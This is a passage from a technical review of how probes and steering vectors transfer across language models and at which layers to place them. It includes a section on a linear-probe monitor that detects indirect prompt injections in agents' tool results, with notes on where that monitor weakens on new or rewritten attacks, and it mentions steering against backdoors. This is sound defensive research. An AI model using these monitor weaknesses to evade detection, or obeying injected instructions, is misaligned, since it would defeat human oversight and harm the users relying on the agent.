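The score of 0.57 for re-initialized layers comes from ten of the models. Random layers preserve much of the output vectors' arrangement because the residual stream carries any change through to the last layer, whatever the layers in between add to it. The late layers should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.57 rather than zero, and the trained layers score 0.21 higher than that.

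As another check, Murphy and Brostow removed from each model's table whatever a regression could predict from its output vectors. The remainders still agreed across families, with a CKA of 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. The trained layers therefore contribute some agreement beyond what the output vectors explain.

The rise in agreement with depth is not evidence that layers match by relative depth. Agreement levels off by about 60% of the depth, so a layer 60% of the way through one model might agree just as well with a layer 87% of the way through another. Testing this would require a full affinity matrix of Jacobian-lens vectors.

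### Steering with a carried word vector

Murphy and Brostow then tested whether the vectors work in other models. They used 17 of the models to form 56 ordered pairs, each with a source and a receiver of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation and a ridge map on the Jacobian-lens vectors of 6,000 words. They then mapped the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the 6,000, to the receiver and added each one to the receiver's activations while the model processed 16 short passages.

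The researchers mainly measured a vector's side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and raise it more than that of "carburetor". They recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and correlated the ranking of these changes with the ranking produced by the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

| Map | Correlation at 53% depth | Correlation at 87% depth |
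|---|---|---|
| Ridge map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge map between output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

(For the fourth row, the standard of comparison is the receiver's own output vector.)

At both depths, the rotation's correlation with the pattern of side effects was 92% of the ridge map's. The two maps steered equally strongly at 87% depth, where each raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 on average, compared with 17.3 for the receiver's own vector.

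For the third row, Murphy and Brostow rescaled each model's axes according to how much that model's own word vectors vary along them, then fitted the rotation. This nearly closed the gap, so the rotation alone seems to fall short mostly because the models differ in scale along these axes.

A carried vector can closely match the receiver's own vector even if the two models respond differently to the same word. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models with each model's own vectors, the side effects in the two models correlated at only about 0.44 to 0.51. In the transfer test, the same later layers of the receiver process both vectors, so similar vectors have similar effects. The transfer result is therefore good evidence that the models arrange their word directions similarly, but much weaker evidence that their later layers process those directions similarly.

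Murphy and Brostow also ask why a rotation works so well. The normalisation between layers is part of the answer. It lets researchers rotate a model's residual stream without changing its output, but not stretch it. The angles between directions in each model therefore depend on what the model computes rather than on an arbitrary choice of axes. But normalisation acts on each model separately, so it can't explain why two models end up with similar angles. They conjecture that the models learn the same relations among concepts, but leave testing this to future work.

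### From words to behaviour

Directions for broader behaviour also transfer, but less completely. In a smaller experiment, Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors for seven personality traits between four instruction-tuned models from different families, using a rotation fitted on activations for single words. The transferred vectors changed the traits in the intended direction and had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval: 38% to 78%).

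Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors with probes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using directions for truthfulness and sentiment. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text with no labels for either concept. Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if the receiving model's own probe scored 0.80 and chance was 0.50, a carried probe that kept 87% would score about 0.76.

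Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The two shares are also hard to compare. A probe only has to rank examples correctly, and it can often do so with a somewhat inaccurate direction. The same error may weaken a steering vector more.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) also reported successful steering across models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off).

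An August 2026 study by Agarwal tested steering directions transferred between models, covering all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to a summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred directions had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the receiving model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between transferred directions and the model's own was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The model's own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little steering effect to transfer. The summary does not mention any comparison of depths.

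### Stitching models and sharing features

Model stitching joins the first layers of one model to the later layers of another, as Kotama and colleagues did with Pythia and RWKV. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched models within the same family, using two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained a linear map (with an added constant) from each model's activations to the other's, and penalised the two maps when applying one and then the other didn't return the original activation.

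The stitched models still predicted text, but some lost a lot of accuracy. The model that joined the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium had a prediction error of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07 and worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. Joining Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B in the same way gave an error of 3.28, considerably worse than the 2B model's 2.52. A linear map therefore didn't give the larger model's later layers everything they normally use.

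Single directions transferred better. A probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors between the two Gemma models. These vectors make a model respond in a particular language without being told to. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors that steer the format of responses transferred less well.

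Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one. They mapped the larger model's activation to the smaller model, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back. Together, these three steps form a new autoencoder for the larger model. It was worse than one trained from scratch, but it was a useful starting point for further training. In the Pythia models, starting from it reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by roughly 30% to 50%.

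To see which features transferred, they had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that stayed active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. In the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very poorly. The success of one direction is therefore weak evidence that another will transfer, especially for directions that represent meaning.

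### Weak transfer between small models

The solo project that found low CKA between small models of different families also tested whether probes transfer. It measured CKA on six models but tested transfer on only two pairs. Between two sizes of Llama, a probe transferred from one model to the other separated sports news from other news with 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for the receiving model's own probe. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy was 71% on the same task, 64% on detecting toxic text, and no better than guessing on sentiment.

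The fitting method was probably part of the reason for these weak results. The map between Gemma and Qwen has about 3.5 million entries, and the project fitted it on 10,000 texts. A second map, fitted on the news texts themselves, should have had the advantage but did even worse, at 50%. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes did much better between families, although their models were also several times larger.

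In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried to transfer a whole activation instead of a single direction, by training a small non-linear network to convert a source model's activation for a question into the receiving model's activation for the same question. For three pairs of models (Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2 0.5B to Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B), the converted activation was closest to the receiving model's activation for the correct question, out of 20, in 45% to 50% of cases. Chance was 5%.

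He then gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the last token's activation with the converted one, and let the model write. To score the output, he checked which of the 20 questions was closest to the generated text in the receiver's activations.

| Source and receiver | Right question identified | With an unrelated question's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
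| Qwen2 0.5B to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The first result is seven successes in 30 trials, which is barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.047). The trials cover only ten questions, with three runs each, so they aren't fully independent. Most of the successes were not correct answers. For instance, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

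The failures with Mistral occurred even though its converted activations had looked as good as Phi-3-mini's. One possible cause is that an activation can be close enough to the right one for a nearest-neighbour search to succeed, but not close enough for the receiver's later layers to use it. Cárdenas Piepereit mentions several others, including a poor choice of layer in Mistral and the compressed number format he ran it in.

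### Did matching the depth make a difference?

Few of these experiments varied the depth of one layer while keeping the other fixed.

| Experiment | Relative depths of source and receiver | Did the researchers compare other combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Brostow, between language models | 53% and 53%; 87% and 87% | No |
| Sadeghi and Becker | About 44% in each | Not in the main transfer test |
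| Cárdenas Piepereit | 50% and 50% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% and 33%; 50% and 42%; 77% and 79% | Only by similarity, to choose the receiving layer |
| Solo project, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B | About 70% and just over 80% | Only by similarity, to choose both layers |

Successful transfer in the first two rows shows that matched layers are close enough for a map to work, but not that matching was necessary. A direction present at one layer is often still present several layers later, and a fitted map can correct for some of the changes in between.

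The layers that Chen and colleagues paired are some evidence against an exact match in relative depth. For a fixed layer of the smaller model, they picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with it. They paired layer 3 of 6 in Pythia 70M with layer 4 of 12 in Pythia 160M, although equal relative depth would give layer 6. For the two GPT-2 models, they paired layer 6 of 12 with layer 10 of 24 instead of layer 12. Only the Gemma pair was close to equal relative depth. However, they chose these layers by similarity and left the effect of layer choice on transfer to future work.

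Murphy and Brostow varied the receiving depth when they carried word vectors from language models to image classifiers. With ridge maps from 87% of the language model's depth, the vectors raised the score of the intended image class by an average of 3.87 at 87% of the classifier's depth and 3.68 at 73%. The effect was only about 5% smaller at the mismatched depth. It is uncertain whether the same would hold between two language models.

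The comparison is also imperfect because some layers are easier to steer than others, whatever the source of the vector. Murphy and Brostow steered Qwen3 8B with its own word vectors. At 53% of the model's depth, the intended word became the top candidate for only 52% of words, but at 73% depth this rose to 98.7%. In the 18 other models they tested, the figure at 53% depth was between 92% and 100%. If a vector from another model failed at 53% depth in Qwen3 8B, a researcher could easily blame the map between the models, even though Qwen3 8B's own vectors often fail there too.

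A proper test would divide the effect of each transferred direction by the effect of the receiving model's own direction at the same layer. Researchers could choose five relative depths in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, fit a map for each of the 25 pairs of depths, and transfer the same directions with each map. Relative depth would matter for transfer if the ratios were highest where the two relative depths are equal.

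The experiments that compared many combinations of depths, such as Csordás and colleagues' linear maps and the sparse-autoencoder comparisons, measured how well activations or features match. Their results make the same relative depth a sensible first choice for transferring a direction, but none of them tested whether a transferred direction works better there than at other depths.

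## Which layer should be probed, and does the choice carry over?

Researchers can usually train a probe on a new model instead of moving a fitted direction from another one, so they only have to choose a layer. If a probe works well at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, they could try layer 35 of an 80-layer model, which is at the same relative depth. But a probe may not work equally well at matching layers, because it can rely on small differences in activations that hardly affect which texts are neighbours.

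The accuracy a probe loses at the carried-over layer, compared with the new model's best layer, is a more useful measure of whether a choice carries over than the distance between the two models' best layers. If the new model's top twenty layers score within 0.01 of each other, a probe can miss the best layer by eight layers within that group and lose almost no accuracy.

### Why the last layer is often not the best

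Researchers have traditionally read a network's activations from its last layer. This makes sense for a network trained on a single task, where accuracy tends to rise up to the last layer. But a language model's last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. If an angry film review breaks off at "starring Tom", the next token is probably a surname, and the reviewer's anger helps little in predicting it.

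The anger may still matter for later words. In a transformer, attention gives later tokens access to this token's activation at every layer except the last, whose output is used only to predict the next token. Training therefore favors keeping such information in the middle layers, even when it isn't needed in the last layer.

In *Layer by Layer*, published in 2025, Skean and colleagues compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's activations as a summary of a text, for example to classify texts or group similar ones. Intermediate layers often did better than the last one, both in transformers and in state-space models. To explain this, they measured how much information each layer's activations contain, how the activations are arranged, and how much they change when the text changes slightly. One of these measures is the entropy of a text's token activations:

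entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along their i-th principal direction. With two directions, equal shares give an entropy of 0.69, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. In models that process text from left to right, the entropy tends to dip in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues take this as a sign that these layers discard detail about individual tokens and keep more generally useful information.

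In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (ICLR 2025), Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the middle of models instead of a dip. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its activations vary locally. A curved sheet of paper, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it sits in three-dimensional space. In five language models and on three text collections, the intrinsic dimension peaked at intermediate depth. Layers around this peak were the first whose activations worked well for other tasks, and they also predicted each other across models.

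The two results are compatible because the entropy compares tokens within one text, while the intrinsic dimension compares different texts. A layer can give all the tokens of a text similar activations and still distinguish between texts in many ways.

The peak could also help in choosing a layer. Finding it requires no labels, so a researcher could locate it in a new model and start testing probes there. Testing whether this works better than converting relative depth would require a direct comparison.

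Experiments on image models test more directly whether the training task determines where accuracy is highest. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of a pretrained image model. When the images used for probing differed a lot from the pretraining images, probes on intermediate layers were the most accurate. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the images used for probing, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers.

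### A default at 60% of the depth

In the same study, Odonnat and colleagues looked for a fixed place to probe language models. They probed nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged activations over each text's tokens and compared eight points inside every layer, including the residual stream at the end of the layer.

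The best point to probe was usually the layer's second normalisation. This step rescales each token's vector after the attention part has added its output to the residual stream and before the vector enters the feed-forward part. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with probing the residual stream at the last layer.

| Where the probe reads | Average change | Range across the nine models |
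|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% of the depth | +0.5 | −1.1 to +1.3 |
| Second normalisation at 60% of the depth | +2.4 | +2.0 to +3.5 |
| Best layer and point in each model | +2.9 | +2.0 to +4.1 |

Moving the probe to 60% of the depth helped only a little until the researchers also changed where inside the layer they probed. One possible reason is the averaging. If one token's vector is fifty times as long as the others, it dominates an average of the raw activations, but normalising each vector first gives all tokens a similar weight.

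The fixed default came within 0.7 points of the best choice in every model, which also supports choosing a layer by relative depth rather than by number. The best depth for the second normalisation was near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 and around 70% in Qwen3. That range covers layers 8 to 11 in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and layers 24 to 34 in the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B, so no single layer number would suit both models.

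The comparison slightly favors the default, because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% after seeing the results for the same nine models. Choosing the depth from eight models and testing it on the ninth would be fairer. The averages also hide differences between tasks. The default beat the last layer in 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

It doesn't extend to image models either. For those, Odonnat and colleagues recommend probing the last layer, just after the non-linear step in its feed-forward part.

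### A plateau in three models

Studies of probes often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for angry reviews scores three angry reviews 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two calm ones 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one angry and one calm review, the angry review scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

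The strongest evidence that a choice of layer carries over comes from Sadeghi and Becker. They trained probes at ten relative depths, from 1/8 to 7/8, in the three models from their transfer experiments. Two have 32 layers, and the third, Gemma 3 12B, has 48. The probes covered truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model would find the correct answer to a trivia question in six attempts.

From 3/8 of the depth upwards, AUROC varied by less than 0.04 for every model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance to use layers at about 44% of the depth. They later checked this choice by picking the best layer on one half of their test data and measuring it on the other half. The layer at 44% was never more than 0.006 worse.

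The start of the plateau also fits relative depth better than layer number. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the sentiment probe reached 0.960 at layer 12 (37.5% depth). In Gemma, it scored 0.922 at layer 12 (25% depth) and reached 0.975 at layer 18 (37.5% depth). Gemma is the only deeper model in this comparison, but the two rules do give different layers for it.

### Reading and steering favour different layers

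A layer where a property is easy to read can be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the three models at each of the ten depths. Their steering vector for truthfulness was the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. They measured how much it raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one.

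| Relative depth | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Gemma | Steering: Llama | Steering: Qwen | Steering: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 | −0.016 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| 31% | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.455 | 0.269 | 0.246 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.561 |
| 62.5% | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| 87.5% | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.011 | 0.136 | 0.033 |

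At 62.5% of the depth, the probes were almost as accurate as at 44%, but steering had lost about 80% or more of its effect. Steering therefore works best in a fairly narrow range of layers. The model has probably already used the information by the later layers. It can still be read from the residual stream there, but changing it has little effect on the answer.

The steering effects at different depths are not strictly comparable, because Sadeghi and Becker limited each vector's side effects on unrelated text, and this limit varied from layer to layer. In Llama, the limit was about 15 times as high at layer 28 as at layer 4, so a stricter limit can't explain why late layers steered so poorly.

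The pattern was different for sentiment, where the effect kept growing up to the last depth tested in Qwen and levelled off after the middle in Llama. This may be because the measure compares the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible" as the next token, and even a late layer can affect those probabilities directly.

Even within a single layer, the best direction also depends on whether it is used for probing or steering. At 44% of Gemma's depth, the steering vector for truthfulness steered well but had an AUROC of only 0.596 when used as a probe. Probing success is therefore a poor guide to where to steer, and a researcher who needs both a probe and a steering vector should search for each separately.

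### A monitor for prompt injection

The best layer varied much more in a study of a safety monitor. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an indirect prompt injection. This is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The probe reads an activation just before the model starts its reply.

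The probe is part of a defence that inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe raises an alarm. On a difficult set of tests, this reduced the share of successful attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 0%.

Dong and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of eight models, using eight settings that each combined a type of attack, a set of tasks and a system prompt (the standing instructions for the agent). They then tested the probes on 16 settings in which all three were new. The table shows the layer with the highest AUROC on these new settings.

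| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 |

(For Kimi-K3, the paper's main results give 0.977 instead of 0.960.)

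Relative depth doesn't help predict these peaks. Only four of the 28 pairs among the eight models have peaks within 10 percentage points of each other, and randomly placed peaks would give about five such pairs. Models in the same family don't always match either. One of the three Qwen3.5 models peaks at 6%, and the other two peak at 28% and 29%.

One reason may be that the probes detect different things in different models. In a separate analysis, Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with how strongly each model endorsed various descriptions of its situation. In some models, the scores tracked the general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection, while in others they tracked a more concrete cue, such as a tool result that seemed to contain malicious instructions. When several cues can predict a label, there is no single depth at which we should expect the label to be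 easiest to read.

### Sharp peaks and plateaus

Knowing which layer is best doesn't tell us how much worse a probe would score at other layers. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer is 34, almost at the end, but probes at layers 12, 18 and 24 scored between 0.966 and 0.972 in a separate run. Moving from layer 34 to layer 12, a third of the way through, would therefore lower the score by about 0.01.

Dong and colleagues also trained probes at four neighbouring tokens around the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They did this at every layer of two models, so readers can compare the best layer with the average.

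| Token position | Qwen3-8B: best layer | Qwen3-8B: average over layers | Qwen3.5-9B: best layer | Qwen3.5-9B: average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.980 (layer 24) | 0.950 | 0.933 (layer 7) | 0.777 |
| Second | 0.976 (layer 34) | 0.948 | 0.926 (layer 2) | 0.718 |
| Third | 0.973 (layer 33) | 0.936 | 0.925 (layer 14) | 0.837 |
| Fourth | 0.976 (layer 31) | 0.936 | 0.944 (layer 7) | 0.843 |

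Picking a layer at random in Qwen3-8B would lose 0.03 to 0.04 on average, so the choice of layer matters little there. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average loss is between 0.09 and 0.21, and the best layer moves from 2 to 14 between neighbouring tokens. Because the best layer can change this much within one model, we can't expect to find it by converting a relative depth from another model.

All these layers did well on the training examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC averaged over layers was at least 0.975 at each of the four positions. The layers differed only on new attacks, tasks and system prompts, so a researcher who compared them on the training data could easily have picked one that fails in those settings.

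This may also partly explain the contrast with Sadeghi and Becker's results. They tested their probes on new questions and reviews from the same datasets as the training examples. Their plateau might be narrower on other kinds of truthfulness questions.

The best layer in a single model can also change with the texts. In Gemma-4-31B, the best layer moved from 53 to 7 when Dong and colleagues tested the same probes on attacks that another model had rewritten to be more effective. Odonnat and colleagues found a similar shift in image models. They trained probes on clean pictures and tested them on distorted ones, and the stronger the distortion, the earlier the best layer was.

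Another option is to avoid choosing a layer in the new model. Dong and colleagues ran the text of other models' sessions through Qwen3-8B and applied the probe they had already trained on that model. It detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. This works because an injected instruction is visible in the text. The method would be less suitable for detecting a property of the monitored model itself, such as whether that model knows an answer.

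### Emotions, task categories and letters

Other studies report best layers for different properties, though some of these figures are less informative than they look. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It computed a vector for each of 21 emotions by averaging activations over short passages and subtracting the average across all 21. The best layers were between 25% and 58% of model depth.

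The relative depths of the best layers were more similar within model families than across them. The best layer was at 39% of the depth in Llama 3.2 3B, 38% in Llama 3.1 8B, about 41% in Mistral 7B and about 54% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Gemma 3 1B was an exception, with its best layer at 35% in the base model and 58% in the instruction-tuned version. If this pattern holds more widely, a layer choice carries over more safely between two Llama models than from a Llama to a Qwen model. The Qwen3.5 models in the prompt-injection study are a reason not to rely on it.

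However, Jeong didn't choose these layers by how well a probe could recognise emotions. He chose the layer where the average cosine similarity between the 21 vectors was lowest, on the assumption that the emotions are furthest apart there. But subtracting the overall average makes the vectors add up to zero, which severely limits what this criterion can detect. For n such vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity is always

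−1 / (n − 1)

With 21 emotions, the lowest possible average is −0.05 at any layer, so the criterion mostly reflects how unequal the vectors' lengths are. Even at the lowest possible average, a probe may be unable to tell some emotions apart. For example, if two of four emotions have the vector (1, 0) and the other two have (−1, 0), the average is −1/3, the minimum for four emotions, but the emotions in each pair have identical vectors. The range from 25% to 58% is therefore weak evidence about where to put a probe.

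In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise which of 16 categories a prompt belonged to. He had only 215 prompts, and this was the limiting factor. The categories became readable in broadly the same order across the models, with spatial navigation and logical reasoning among the earlier ones. The models differed more in their late layers, where accuracy dropped in Mistral 7B.

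The exact ranking of layers depended heavily on preprocessing. Bouwens normally rescaled every coordinate to the same average and spread. The ranking from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the original one, and scaling each activation to length 1 gave a correlation of 0.101. This isn't surprising with about 13 prompts per category, and Bouwens recommends comparing only early, middle and late layers. A probe that reuses an earlier probe's choice of layer should therefore also use its preprocessing.

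Model size can also affect which depth is best. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked 16 models questions about the spelling of words, such as the last letter of "cat", and trained probes at the point where the answer should begin. Accuracy first rose at about 10% of the depth, by a similar amount in all the models. It rose again after the halfway point, by much more in larger models. An early layer that seems good enough in a small model could therefore be a poor choice in a large one.

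The right layer also depends on which token the probe reads, so a layer number or relative depth means little unless the study also names the token. At the word's own tokens, 73% of the readable information about its last letter was present before the first layer. The word's length was hardly readable there, but it was readable at the answer position.

### Why the best of many layers looks too good

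Reporting the highest score over all layers makes a probe look better than it is, just as picking the best pair of layers inflates a similarity score. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 0.80, and a researcher tests them on 200 texts. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average 0.86, about 2.1 standard errors above the true value. With 80 layers, it would average 0.87. The researcher would report an improvement of six or seven percentage points even though all the layers are equally good.

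In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers are similar. Acharya and colleagues measured it on their spelling tasks by probing 12 layers of each model. They split the examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part using only the other two. Without this precaution, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the task. That is small for a probe that beats guessing by 30 points, but it could account for a reported gain of one or two points over another method.

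The AUROC figures for the prompt-injection monitor have this bias too, since Dong and colleagues chose each best layer on the same 16 settings they used for the final scores. They acknowledge this and present the figures as the strongest signal in each model. Luck could matter even for GLM-5.2, whose 16 settings contain 22,691 decisions, because decisions in the same setting share an attack, a set of tasks and a system prompt. If most of the variation is between settings, the effective sample size is closer to 16. For practical use, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on a separate set of labelled examples.

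### From Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 70B

Suppose a researcher has a good probe at layer 14 of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, and wants one for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. Layer 14 is at 43.75% of Mistral's depth, so the matching layer in Llama is 80 × 14/32 = 35. Allowing for an error of 10% of Llama's depth, or eight layers, in either direction, the researcher would test layers 27 to 43.

Early layers need a wider search. Layer 8 of Mistral converts to layer 20 of Llama, and the same allowance gives layers 12 to 28. But the two models' early layers seem to match almost one to one (see the earlier section on uneven stretching). If so, the counterpart of Mistral's layer 8 is around Llama's layer 8, which is outside that range. Searching Llama's layers 8 to 28 would cover both possibilities.

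Layer numbers also depend on the software, so they are worth checking. Some tools number the layers from 0, while the Transformers library returns a list that begins with the word vectors from before the first layer. The output of layer 14 in one of those tools is therefore entry 15 in the list. An error of one layer hardly matters on a plateau, but it could matter in a model like Qwen3.5-9B.

The evidence suggests the following procedure.

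1. **Convert.** Multiply the relative depth of the original layer by the new model's number of layers, and keep the same token position and preprocessing.
2. **Test a window.** Train a probe at every layer within 10% of the depth on either side. For an early layer, extend the window down to the original layer number. If the best score is at the edge of the window, widen it.
3. **Choose on held-out data.** Compare the layers on examples that the probes weren't trained on, including some from a different source. Keep related examples, such as answers to the same question, on the same side of the split.
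4. **Test on a new distribution.** Fix the layer, then measure the probe once on a further kind of text that played no part in training or in the choice.

If several neighbouring layers score almost the same in step 3, the middle layer of the group is a safer choice than the one with the highest score. Suppose layers 31 to 40 of Llama score within 0.005 of each other, with layer 40 slightly ahead. With a few hundred examples, a lead that small is probably due to chance. Layer 35 or 36 has good layers on both sides, so it is less likely to fail if the range of good layers shifts a little on new texts.

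The window in step 2 is optional for many probes. A single run of the model produces the activations at every layer, so testing all 80 layers requires only more storage and more small classifiers. For 10,000 texts and one token per text, Llama's activations at all layers take up about 13 gigabytes (8,192 numbers per activation, two bytes each). Labeling need not take much work either, since Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 on new settings with 256 training examples.

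A window saves more storage when the probe uses every token. With 500 tokens per text, the 13 gigabytes become 6.6 terabytes, which searching only 17 layers reduces to 1.4 terabytes. Steering benefits even more, because each layer needs its own runs of the model. Testing fewer layers also reduces how much chance inflates the best layer's score. If errors were independent, the best of 17 equally good layers would score about 1.8 standard errors too high, compared with 2.4 for the best of 80.

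Searching only a narrow window of layers is risky for a safety monitor. The best layer of Qwen3-8B converts to layer 30 in Qwen3.5-9B, and a search around layer 30 would miss layer 2. A full sweep would have found layer 2, but only if the researcher compared the layers on attacks unlike those in the training data.
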